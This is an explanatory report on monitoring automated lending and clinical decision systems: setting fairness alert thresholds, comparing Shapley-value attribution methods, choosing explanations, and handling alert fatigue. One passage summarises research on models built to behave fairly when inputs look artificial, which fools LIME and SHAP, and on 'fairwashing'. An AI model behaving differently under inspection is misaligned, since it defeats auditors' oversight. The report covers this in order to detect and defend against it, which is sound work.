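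A lender that wants a warning in time has to accept some false ones. This lender's monthly estimate of the gap is typically off by about 1.4 points. If an alert goes out whenever the estimate exceeds 4 points, it will catch a true gap of 5 points in about three months out of four, but it will also go out in about one month out of four when the true gap is a steady 3 points. Lowering the warning level to 3.2 points catches a true gap of 5 in 90% of months, but also triggers alerts in 44% of months when the gap is 3 and in 19% when it is 2. The warning zone therefore has to begin nearly 2 points below the limit, and many alerts will concern systems that are still within the limit.

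Demanding strong evidence of a breach creates the opposite problem, a late alert. If the true gap were 8 points, the lender would need about seven weeks of data for an 80% chance that a 95% interval for the gap lay entirely above 5 points. By then it would have made decisions on about 2,500 people from the smaller group and approved about 200 fewer of them than it would have at the larger group's approval rate.

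Published tests look more encouraging because they involve larger breaches. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial monitoring service that Amazon tested on census data with a true gap of about 20 points. Its alarms were almost always right with around 2,000 records and often right with 200. But the breaches were about 9 and 20 points beyond the acceptable range, and for the lender in this example, the margin after 200 applicants would be 19 points. Results from *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) on similar data are closer to the lender's problem. In batches of 1,000 records, intervals for the gap were 6.7 to 10.9 points wide from end to end, and the alert limit was 10 points. Some batches set off an alert, although the full dataset did not. The paper's explanation is genuine variation between batches, but with intervals that wide, chance is at least as good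 an explanation.

Two other designs make better use of incoming data. One is a cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses over time so that a modest but persistent gap eventually sets off an alert. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), each reading adds its excess over 11 points, and the alert comes when the total passes 10. A single reading of 22 points is enough, while a steady 13 points takes six readings. Because counting starts above the paper's 10-point limit, this version can only confirm a breach after it happens. A lender that wants earlier warning could start counting at 3 points. The paper tested the design only on simulated drift.

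The other design suits a limit on the month's actual decisions. Cano and colleagues describe a program that changes a decision when the chance of ending a period within the target range falls too low. A lender could use the same calculation to send an alert instead. If the gap is 4 points halfway through the month and the underlying rates stay at 60% and 56%, the chance of ending the month above 5 points is about 15%. Whether 15% deserves an alert depends on how serious a breach would be, but an alert at that point would give the reviewer two weeks to respond.

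### When a change in explanations sets off the alert

Some monitors track feature attributions instead of decisions and outcomes, in the hope that the attributions will change before the model's results do. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) notes that both Amazon and Google offer attribution monitoring.

Amazon's version calculates SHAP attributions for the training data and for recent cases, ranks the inputs by importance in each, and compares the rankings using a score called NDCG. The score is 1 if the order hasn't changed and falls further when highly ranked inputs drop. Each input's original importance counts in full if the input now ranks first, and is divided by 1.58 if it ranks second and by 2 if it ranks third. The score is the sum of these values divided by what the sum would have been under the original order. The system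 sends an alert if the score is below 0.9.

Suppose income used to move applicants' scores by 5 points on average, debt by 3 and payment history by 2. If debt overtakes income, NDCG is 0.91 and nobody gets an alert. If payment history jumps from last to first, NDCG is 0.84 and an alert goes out. If income's influence triples and income still ranks first, NDCG remains exactly 1, so even this large change triggers no alert.

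Comparing whole distributions of attributions can reveal changes that monitoring each input separately would miss. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives an example with two inputs that are independent at first and later rise and fall together. Each input's own distribution stays the same, but its attributions change, at least in versions of SHAP that account for correlations.

A fairness monitor can compare attributions between groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines equal treatment as attributions having the same distribution in every group. This is stricter than demographic parity. If a model approved men mainly for their incomes and women mainly for their payment histories, approval rates could match while the attributions differed. This definition may be too strict for an alarm, since any model that uses income will fail the test if the groups'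 incomes differ.

In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested whether attributions change early enough to be useful in models that classify networks, such as patterns of payments between accounts. They altered the data gradually and recorded when the attributions shifted and when the share of the model's prediction sets containing the right answer fell below 90%. In four kinds of gradual change, the attribution alarm came 8 to 14.5 steps before the failure, where a step was a batch of 64 cases. In one of the four, the early warning came from a second signal that they added afterwards, and the original signal came 14 steps too late.

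The warning depends on the model having a fallback. For example, a model might be able to recognise risky borrowers from either their debts or their payment histories. If debt data gradually become less informative, the model relies more on payment history, and the attributions shift while its predictions are still good. The predictions fail only when payment history deteriorates too. In the experiments, 18 of 30 models had a good enough fallback. When the researchers removed parts of the network, those models typically gave 29 steps of warning, while models without a good fallback typically gave none. Sudden changes also came without warning. The main signal missed one kind of harmful drift in all 30 runs, although the second signal detected it.

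These experiments measured lost reliability, not unfairness. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, came closer to testing fairness by adding artificial noise to COMPAS data. The rate at which the model wrongly labelled people as likely to reoffend rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. SHAP rankings stayed largely stable, and age, one of the altered inputs, was never among the top five. A monitor based on feature attributions could easily have missed these increases.

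Zafar and colleagues' system combines several signals, and it recommended an audit in all 22 of their main tests. But the data had changed in every test, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would have done just as well. In one case, the system recommended an audit even though the model's ability to rank cases had barely changed. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false alarms and alert fatigue.

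Attributions also change for ordinary reasons. An advertising campaign may bring in younger applicants, for whom the model works equally well. A supplier may start reporting income by the year instead of by the month, which needs fixing but isn't evidence of the lender's attitude to any group. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* gives the example of a lender that made age an optional field on its form. But sometimes a shift accompanies a real problem. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) describes a hospital risk model whose performance dropped in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread, while shortness of breath and chest pain became more important in its attributions. The paper suggests that regular checks of attributions could help hospitals decide when to update a model.

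According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), attributions can also describe a model less faithfully for minority groups, and people can manipulate attributions to hide discrimination. An attribution alarm is therefore best used as a prompt to check the groups' actual results, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that those results are fair.

### Small, overlapping and unrecorded groups

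A group that makes up 1% of the lender's applicants has 100 applicants a month. The margin of error for the approval gap is about 10 points after a month and about 3 points after a year. This makes a 5-point limit hard to enforce for such a group, however good the software is.

Combining traits makes groups even smaller, but ignoring the combinations can hide unfairness. Suppose a lender approves 80% of young men and older women, but only 60% of older men and young women, and the four groups are the same size. The approval rate is then 70% for men, for women, for young applicants and for older applicants, so a monitor that checks sex and age separately will find no gap.

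Checking every combination of groups produces more false alarms, just as checking repeatedly does. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the lender can expect one or two a month. The standard correction makes each confidence interval about 60% wider, and returning it to its original width takes about 2.6 times as much data.

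An alternative that doesn't need large groups is to check one person at a time. *Taming the AI Monster*, by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, describes a monitor for university admissions that compares each real applicant with very similar invented ones. If a small change in the inputs produces a large change in the score, the monitor alerts a human overseer. At the lender, it might find that an applicant who scored 21% would have scored 14% with a different postcode. The alert comes in time to change the decision on that applicant, and the invented applicant helps to explain the alert. Someone still has to define which applicants count as similar, and a person has to judge whether the difference in scores is justified. The method can also miss a gap between groups if scores change smoothly between similar applicants.

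All group monitors need to know who belongs to which group. Lenders often don't record race or ethnicity, and the law may restrict them from asking. Group membership can be estimated, as in Colorado's draft rule for life insurers, but errors in the estimates usually make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the lender had to guess its applicants' sex and guessed wrongly for 20% of men and 20% of women, regardless of whether it approved them. The men's approval rate would appear to be 78.8% instead of 80%, and the women's 75.2% instead of 74%. The 6-point gap, which breaches the limit, would look like 3.6 points and set off no alert. If the errors are related to the decisions, for instance because the guesses rely on postcodes that also affect the scores, the gap can look too large.

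### Limits that conflict

An organisation that sets limits on several fairness measures may be unable to meet them all. When equalized odds holds exactly, the gap in approval rates between two groups equals the difference in their repayment rates multiplied by the difference between the model's approval rates for people who would repay and people who would default. In the table, that is 12 points × (0.90 − 0.40), or 6 points. The gap can disappear only if both groups repay equally often or if the model approves both kinds of borrower at the same rate, which would make it useless.

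Limits that allow small differences can sometimes be met together. The lender could approve 50 more women who would repay, if it could identify them. That would reduce the gap in approval rates to 5 points and create a gap of only 1.5 points among applicants who would repay. With the approval rates in the table, 5-point limits on all three differences can be met together as long as the groups' repayment rates differ by no more than 20 points.

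If repayment rates differed by 30 points, the lender would break at least one of these limits unless its decisions depended much less on who would repay. Approving everyone, for example, would satisfy all three. Without such a change, adjusting the cut-offs to stop one alert would trigger another. A reviewer can't resolve that conflict when the alert arrives, so the organisation has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

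## Choosing the explanation shown with an alert

An organisation also has to decide beforehand which explanation reviewers will see with an alert. The options include feature attributions, counterfactuals, similar past cases, a statement of uncertainty and short written reasons, and each helps reviewers answer a different question.

### Dividing up a score

Suppose an applicant scores 21%, just over the lender's 20% limit, while the average applicant scores 12%. A feature attribution accounts for the 9-point difference. Heavy credit card use adds 6 points, a missed payment adds 5, and a long time with the same employer takes off 2:

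12 + 6 + 5 − 2 = 21

SHAP gets such figures from the Shapley value, a 1953 method for dividing a payoff among the members of a group. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the number of points credited to input i, and d is the number of inputs. S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the model's expected score when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in the expected score when input i becomes known too. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula adds up the weighted changes for every S. The result is the average change in the expected score when input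 i is revealed, if the inputs are revealed one at a time in random order.

Suppose heavy card use alone would raise this applicant's score by 4 points and the missed payment alone by 3, but both together would raise it by 11. Card use then adds 4 points if it is counted first and 8 if it is counted second. The two orders are equally likely, so card use gets the average, 6 points. The missed payment adds 3 or 7 points, so it gets 5.

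These averages can mislead a reviewer who discovers that the missed payment was the bank's mistake. Subtracting 5 points would give a score of 16%, but the expected score with no payment information is 14%, and a confirmed clean record could lower it further. To get the corrected score, the reviewer has to correct the input and run the model again.

Attributions also depend on who else applies. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) notes that in a linear model, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by its difference from the average. If each year with the same employer takes 0.25 points off the score, someone with eight years more than average gets a Shapley value of −2 for that input. If the average rose by four years, the same person would get −1, even though their file and score had not changed.

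### Several methods with one name

"Shapley value" names a family of methods. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to supply a value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several ways to do this. The software can use a fixed reference value, draw values at random from past applicants (the marginal method), or draw only from past applicants who match the current applicant on the known inputs (the conditional method).

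The choice between the marginal and conditional methods can change the order of the reasons. Suppose a model scores heavy card users at 30% and everyone else at 10%, and does not use postcodes. Half of all applicants are heavy card users, but in one postcode 80% are. For a heavy card user who lives there, the marginal method gives card use 10 points and postcode none. Under the conditional method, knowing only the postcode raises the expected score from 20% to 26%, so card use gets 7 points and postcode gets 3. An unrelated input worth 2 points would rank above postcode under the marginal method but below it under the conditional method.

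Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression. The model did not use seven of its ten inputs, but the conditional method gave all seven some credit. They prefer a fixed reference value, which always gives unused inputs zero credit. Someone still has to choose that value, and data of this kind rarely have a neutral one, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight versions of the Shapley value.

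*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the marginal and conditional methods agree only when the inputs are independent. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that both are valid, but for different users. The marginal method explains the model alone, while the conditional method explains the model together with the links in the data. A reviewer looking for a wrong input is better off with the marginal method, because it gives no credit to inputs the model ignores, and correcting those can't change the score. However, the marginal method also tests the model on impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

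### Counterfactuals close to the limit

The attribution explains why the applicant scored 9 points above average, but only the last of those points caused her to be declined. A counterfactual shows what would have changed the decision. Suppose she would have scored 19.7% if she had used 60% of her card limit instead of 70%, 19.8% if she had asked for $11,000 instead of $12,000, and 19.6% if the missed payment had been four months older. Any one of these changes would have got her the loan.

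Close cases have many small counterfactuals because a small change in the score is enough to reverse the decision. If the score falls by 0.13 points for each percentage point of card use, our applicant needs to cut her card use by about 8 percentage points. Someone who scored 35% would need to cut theirs by about 115 percentage points, which is impossible, so only a change to another input or several changes at once could reverse that decision.

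For any applicant near a limit, several small changes would each reverse the decision. This is as true of an applicant approved at 19% as of one who was refused, so listing the changes adds little to what the score already shows. The list may also mislead a reviewer into thinking a refusal was arbitrary because any of three small changes would have led to approval.

The size of the score change is more informative. Using less of her card limit moved this applicant's score by 1.3 points, which is unremarkable. A drop from 21% to 14% with a different postcode, as in the earlier example, would deserve investigation however close the case is. An alert should therefore show the new score as well as the new decision.

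A counterfactual also describes how the model behaves, not how likely the applicant is to repay. She could lower her score by borrowing from a relative to pay down her card, but that wouldn't make her any more likely to repay.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested counterfactuals on computer-security alerts. An on-screen panel described a change that would have lowered an alert's priority, and sliders let people try other changes. One senior analyst said that counterfactuals showed "how much I should care". But participants spent about 21 seconds on an alert with a counterfactual, compared with 17 on one with a short written rationale, and they rated counterfactuals the most demanding of the four formats. The study had only 24 participants, half of them graduate students.

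### Past cases, uncertainty and written reasons

An alert can also show how similar applications turned out. Examples are easy to grasp, but a few are weak evidence about risk. If the true risk is 20%, a group of five similar borrowers will include no defaulters about a third of the time. Even with 50 borrowers, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The lender also has few examples from above the limit because it made almost no loans there. Past cases are more useful for showing whether an application is unusual. If even the closest match looks quite different, the model had few similar cases to learn from.

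An alert can state uncertainty about the outcome or about the score itself. A score of 21% already expresses uncertainty about whether this applicant will repay, but it doesn't show how far to trust the 21%. If several equally good models put her anywhere from 14% to 29%, the scores can't show which side of the limit she belongs on, and the reviewer needs other evidence. A plain warning may be more helpful than a range. Rajhans suggests messages such as "Training data did not include this device type." A lender's version might warn that the model was trained on very few applicants with income from abroad.

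Reason codes are short standard sentences that software generates from the attributions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a review screen that showed the four largest attributions as bars, along with sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Such codes are quick to read and easy to file, but they leave out the size of each attribution. Our applicant's codes would be "card use is high" and "recent missed payment", and someone who scored 45% might get the same ones. The codes also repeat any error in the attributions, without indicating any uncertainty.

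### Explanations fast enough for a live decision

An exact Shapley calculation covers every combination of inputs. Three inputs have 8 combinations, 22 have about 4 million, and the 54 inputs in the fraud data that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used have about 18 quadrillion. KernelSHAP, a common shortcut, tries a sample of the combinations, but it can still run the model thousands of times for each case. Specialised methods for models built from decision trees are much faster.

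For other models, developers can do most of the computation in advance by training a second model, the explainer, to produce the attributions. This is called amortisation. During training, they hide random sets of inputs from past cases and record the main model's scores. They then adjust the explainer until its attributions add up to those scores as closely as possible. Once trained, the explainer produces every attribution for a live case in one pass, within milliseconds. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) showed that an explainer can learn this way without anyone first calculating the correct Shapley values.

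An explainer can be trained on rough estimates because random errors tend to cancel out over many cases. In *Stochastic Amortization* (2024), an explainer trained on noisy KernelSHAP estimates was about as accurate as KernelSHAP run with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per case, roughly ten times as many as were used to produce the training estimates.

The explainer adds errors of its own. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe their explainers as close to a long KernelSHAP calculation, but the two picked the same top input about 90% of the time with a fixed reference value of zero, 63% with the conditional method, and 53% with counterfactuals as reference points. With the counterfactual version, a reviewer would see a different main reason from the one the long calculation gives in nearly half of cases. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains models of time-series data, also describes its fast version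 as giving up some faithfulness for speed.

Whether to trade accuracy for speed depends on volume. A payment firm that wants attributions for every card transaction needs them in milliseconds. The lender in the earlier example reviews 800 applications a month, so it could use the slower, more accurate calculation, even if each one took a minute. An explainer also has to be retrained whenever the main model changes, or it will keep describing the old one.

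### How explanations go wrong

Explanations are unstable when two almost identical applicants get different main reasons, or when the same applicant gets different reasons on a second run. LIME, another attribution method, is prone to this because it makes random changes to a case and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), two LIME runs on the same cases produced rankings with a correlation of 0.944, where 1 is a perfect match. Grouping an input such as age into bands changed the rankings less than rerunning LIME did.

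Stability also depends on the model. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) repeated SHAP on 30 samples of transactions and measured how consistently it ranked the inputs, with 1 meaning identical rankings every time. A decision-tree model scored 0.99 and a neural network for sequences scored 0.50, so a lender has to test stability on its own model. Our applicant's two main reasons are worth 6 and 5 points. A small variation could reverse their order, so it would be better to present them as a tie.

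Different methods can also disagree about the same case. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into this in their daily work. The study compared six methods on four tasks, and Sarpong and Commey report that the median correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so some disagreement is unavoidable. Uddin and Aziz found a correlation of 0.49 even between the results of two SHAP programs applied to the same neural network.

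Many of these disagreements arise because the methods measure slightly different things, for instance by treating absent inputs differently. This creates a risk that someone will compare several explanations and keep the most convenient one. An organisation can prevent this by choosing the method and its settings before the system goes live.

Explanations can also agree with each other and still be inaccurate. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to 27 models with similar accuracy at predicting wine quality. LIME picked the same top input for almost every wine and every model, while SHAP found some differences between the models. LIME's consistency may come from its simplifications. In a separate test, both methods' attributions failed to match the models' responses to changed inputs in about 14% of the comparisons.

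Proxies are harder to spot because the explanation may be accurate. Suppose a lender removes sex from its model but keeps part-time work, and most of its part-time applicants are women. An attribution might give 3 points to part-time work and none to sex, which correctly describes the model. The warning signs are an input that predicts group membership well and a gap between the groups' results. If the software includes sex in a conditional calculation, sex may get some credit because of its link to part-time work. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such credit can mislead people into thinking the model uses the trait itself.

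A model can be designed to make its explanations misleading. LIME and SHAP run artificial variations of a case through the model, and many of these look unlike any real application. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated on real cases but not when the input looked artificial. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, this worked against both methods on income and reoffending data, with little loss of accuracy.

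In 2019, researchers also described "fairwashing", in which a company explains an unfair model by presenting a second model that makes nearly the same predictions but looks fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the predictions are public, as long as auditors rely on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model. It also cites 2023 work that found detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so a fast test that works in every case is unlikely.

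*SHLIME* (2025) repeated the original attack and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were substantially better at detecting the hidden bias. But companies still have a motive to deceive, because appearing fair helps them with regulation and public image, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out. A lender has little reason to fool its own reviewers, but a vendor that supplies both the model and the explanations might have one. The lender can check by changing a protected trait, or a close proxy for it, in real applications and seeing whether the decisions change.

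### Faithful to the model or useful to the reviewer

A faithful explanation correctly describes how the model reached its score, while a useful one helps a reviewer decide whether the score is right. A common test of faithfulness hides the inputs with the largest attributions and measures how much less certain the model becomes. This test doesn't involve reviewers. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed 3,735 case reviews, standard measures like this one did not predict which explanations people found clear.

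Analysts in security operations centres, who sort through large numbers of alerts about possible attacks, have described what they would find useful. In 2022, Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed ten people at one centre an alert with SHAP and LIME attributions. One participant valued being pointed to data they would never have thought to check. But the group felt the attributions did not explain enough to support a decision. They wanted alerts they could act on, a clear account of what had set each one off, examples for comparison, earlier analyses of the same type of alert, and the model's track record.

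For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24. The interviewees wanted short summaries, recommended next steps and information about their own organisation. They rarely mentioned using detailed attribution graphs or uncertainty figures during live work. Senior analysts, however, wanted more detail for later investigations.

In one of the paper's examples, an attribution for a failed login highlights terms such as "failed password", "invalid user" and "admin". A more useful explanation would show that the same address had tried several machines, that this machine has no legitimate user called "admin", and that the address matches a known attack campaign. Most of this information comes from other records, not the model. A loan reviewer might similarly want to know that the missed payment happened in the week the applicant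 changed banks.

Analysts in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) also wanted reports to explain how the writer had ruled out a false alarm. Attributions don't do this, because they explain the model's conclusion, not the alternatives. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) also identifies practical obstacles, including poor integration with analysts' tools and delays during live investigations.

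The explanations analysts ask for may not make them more accurate. Rastogi and colleagues found that analysts were willing to accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and well supported. In Rajhans's study, novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically. A language model could write a fluent, relevant paragraph that cites factors the scoring model never used. An alert should therefore separate the scoring model's inputs from background information added by a person or another program.

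### Matching the explanation to the question

A reviewer checking for wrong inputs needs marginal attributions, with each input's value, date and source alongside. The attributions show which inputs to check first, which for our applicant are card use and the missed payment. The screen should also let the reviewer correct a value and see the new score, because subtracting the attribution from the old score can give the wrong answer.

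To judge whether a case is unusual, the reviewer needs the closest past cases, the range of scores from several models, and a warning if the training data included few similar applicants. Attributions are little help, because software can produce a tidy set of them even for an application unlike any in the training data. If the case is unusual, the reviewer should give the score less weight and look for evidence outside the model.

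An alert about whether the lender treats a group worse has to show each group's results, with the number of applicants and the margin of error, because no explanation of a single case can settle that question. It also has to show how changing a protected trait or a likely proxy in real applications affects the results. Comparing attributions between groups can then help locate the inputs behind a gap.

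## Getting the alert to someone who can act in time

A well-chosen explanation doesn't help if nobody opens the alert until the lender has paid out the loan or the patient has collapsed. An organisation has to decide how strongly an alert should interrupt a reviewer, who should receive it, and what should happen if nobody answers. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from hospitals, where doctors have received automated warnings for more than twenty years, and from cars that return control to the driver.

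### Interrupting and passive alerts

An interrupting alert stops the reviewer's work until they respond, typically by closing a pop-up or giving a reason. A passive alert, such as an icon next to a patient's name, lets them keep working.

Interrupting alerts are hard to miss, so they suit rare, urgent warnings. But false alerts interrupt people too, and a reviewer who sees enough of them may start closing alerts without reading them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, say "hard stops", which block an order outright, can be useful, but only if hospitals use them judiciously. Passive alerts cause little disruption when they are false, but a busy reviewer can overlook a valid warning.

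The lender could reasonably use both work-queue flags and interruptions. A flag is enough for an applicant who scored 21%, since that decision can wait until a reviewer gets to it. An interruption is easier to justify when the gap in approval rates passes 5 points, because the software will decide on about 330 more applicants over the next day.

### Who receives the alert

Sending an alert to one named person makes it clear who should respond, but the alert fails if that person is off sick. Sending it to a whole team avoids this problem, but each member may assume that a colleague is dealing with it. A compromise is to make one person responsible for responding and send a copy to someone with a different job to do.

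*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI support for doctors and nurses. Some alerts went to the patient's doctor, others to emergency nurses, to a doctor and a pharmacist at once, or to a screen that all the department's staff could see.

One option is to have someone screen alerts before they reach ward staff. At 19 American hospitals, trained nurses working remotely reviewed hourly risk scores and contacted a hospital's rapid response team when they were worried about a patient. After adjustment for differences between patients, those who reached the alert threshold at hospitals running the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than those at hospitals that had not yet started it. The hospitals that started first may also have been better run, which could explain part of the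 difference. Screening spares ward staff many false alerts, but a screener can also fail to pass on a true one.

The recipient also needs the authority to act, or a quick way to reach someone who has it. In two other American emergency departments, the alert went to nurses, who recorded what they intended to do in response. Patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse had recorded an intention to tell the doctor immediately.

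### What happens if nobody answers

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car with an unusually complete plan for when its driver, who may be asleep, doesn't respond to an alert. The car raises the seat, shows a warning and asks the driver to take over within 30 seconds. A tone sounds every five seconds and becomes continuous after 25 seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after 30 seconds, the car stops.

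An organisation can plan escalation by working back from the moment the decision takes effect. A Brazilian bank that can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes might give the first analyst 10 minutes to respond and a second analyst the next 10, which leaves 10 for the review. Escalation works best when analysts usually respond to alerts. If the first analyst doesn't respond because the whole team is overloaded, each unanswered alert produces another one for a colleague who is just as busy.

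Someone also has to choose what the software does by default with a case that nobody reviews in time. The choice depends on how often the alerts are right. Suppose a bank flags payments of $500, and 14% of the flagged payments are fraudulent. Letting an unreviewed payment through costs an average of $70. If wrongly stopping a legitimate payment costs $20 in complaints and support, stopping an unreviewed payment costs an average of about $17, so the bank should stop it. If fewer than about 4% of flagged payments were fraudulent, the bank would do better to let unreviewed payments through.

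Waiting can itself cause harm. A loan applicant can usually wait a day, but a month's delay may mean losing the house they wanted to buy. In a hospital, a patient can get sicker before anyone reads the alert.

Defaults are harder to set for fairness alerts because the whole system is in question. The lender could suspend automatic refusals until someone responds. In the earlier example, it refuses 2,300 applicants a month, or about 77 a day, so each day without a response would add about 15 hours of reviewing at 12 minutes a case. That is a lot of staff time, but it gives managers a strong reason to answer the alert.

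### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 2% of 10,000 cases need a person's attention. A detector that finds 80% of those cases and correctly clears 90% of the rest will flag 160 of the 200 cases that need attention and 980 of the 9,800 that don't. Only 160 of its 1,140 alerts, or 14%, are right.

In general, if b is the share of cases that need attention (the base rate), s the share of those that the detector finds and c the share of the others that it clears, the share of alerts that are right is

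sb / [sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)].

Finding more of the true cases barely helps. A detector that found all 200 would be right in only 17% of its alerts. If the original detector cleared 98% of the other cases instead of 90%, it would be right in 45% of its alerts, because most false alerts come from the many ordinary cases. A higher base rate helps even more. If 20% of the cases needed attention, the original detector would be right in 67% of its alerts. A hospital can raise the base rate by running a detector only on patients who already have signs of infection, although it will then miss anyone whose signs went unrecorded.

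Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and delays in treating it lead to deaths. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent test of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

If only 14% of alerts matter, a reviewer has to check about seven to find one that does. At five minutes per check, that is about 36 minutes of work per real case. The work may be well worth doing if it saves a life, but most of the alerts the reviewer sees are wrong. Skimming them is a sensible response to that experience, even though the result may be a disaster.

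### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug combinations. A doctor overrides an alert by dismissing it and prescribing the drug anyway. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

Reviewers judged many of those overrides appropriate, with the share ranging from 29.4% to 100% depending on the study. Two of the most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Doctors who plan to monitor the patient accept that the risk is real and have chosen another way to manage it. Those who know the patient has tolerated the drug have information that the software didn't take into account. The software may also be using an outdated list of allergies or medicines.

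The share of overrides that were appropriate also varied by alert type. For allergy alerts, it was at least 63% in every study that assessed them, while for drug-interaction alerts it ranged from 0% to 95%. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and Poly and colleagues list all five as finding more adverse drug events with inappropriate overrides.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse examined the records behind 382 passive alerts in a Seoul emergency department. They considered only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) clinically appropriate, but considered 353 of the doctors' responses (92.4%) appropriate.

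The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because doctors wrongly dismissed 15 of the 28 alerts that deserved action. A doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right about the other 354, or 92.7%, slightly better than the real doctors' score. When most alerts are irrelevant, overall accuracy is a very poor measure of whether people catch the few that matter.

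The 7.3% doesn't describe the hospital's alerts in general, because Park and colleagues deliberately sampled from 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode. The doctors' responses were also difficult to judge, and the three reviewers' agreement about them was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The same study found that the usual way of counting heeded alerts can be misleading. The software logged an alert as heeded if the doctor withdrew the order, but many doctors placed the same order again within 48 hours. Of the 182 sampled alerts logged as heeded, at least 155 were overrides. An organisation that counts only the immediate response to an alert may therefore think its alerts change far more decisions than they do.

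### What makes people stop responding

Alert fatigue could arise in at least two ways. People may have too much to sort through at once, or they may get used to a particular alert and stop noticing it. Sending fewer irrelevant alerts should help with overload, while changing an alert's appearance might help people who have grown used to it.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about matters such as vaccines and screening, plus about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

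The results fit overload better than habituation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Seeing more patients made no measurable difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

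These findings come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment, and they aren't fully consistent, since clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Still, repeats are an obvious place to start cutting. They made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug alerts, and a clinician who has already considered a warning about a patient rarely needs it again. For the lender, this means an applicant who resubmits the same form shouldn't trigger a new alert unless something relevant has changed.

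Alerts that are accurate but call for no action can also wear people down. Xie, Liu and He (2026) list such alerts among the sources of nurses' digital workload in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*. They recommend measuring software alerts separately from bedside monitor alarms, because the two have different causes and need different responses. For instance, improving a prediction model won't stop a loose sensor from setting off a monitor alarm.

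### How staff responded to TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) shows that staff don't inevitably ignore alerts. Johns Hopkins introduced this sepsis detector at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area between 2018 and 2019. By March 2020 it had screened 469,419 hospital visits, of which 2.1% involved sepsis, and flagged 82% of the sepsis cases. The detector in the example above caught a similar share, but TREWS correctly left unflagged about 95% of the visits without sepsis, compared with 90% in the example, so about 25% of its alerts were right, compared with about 15%.

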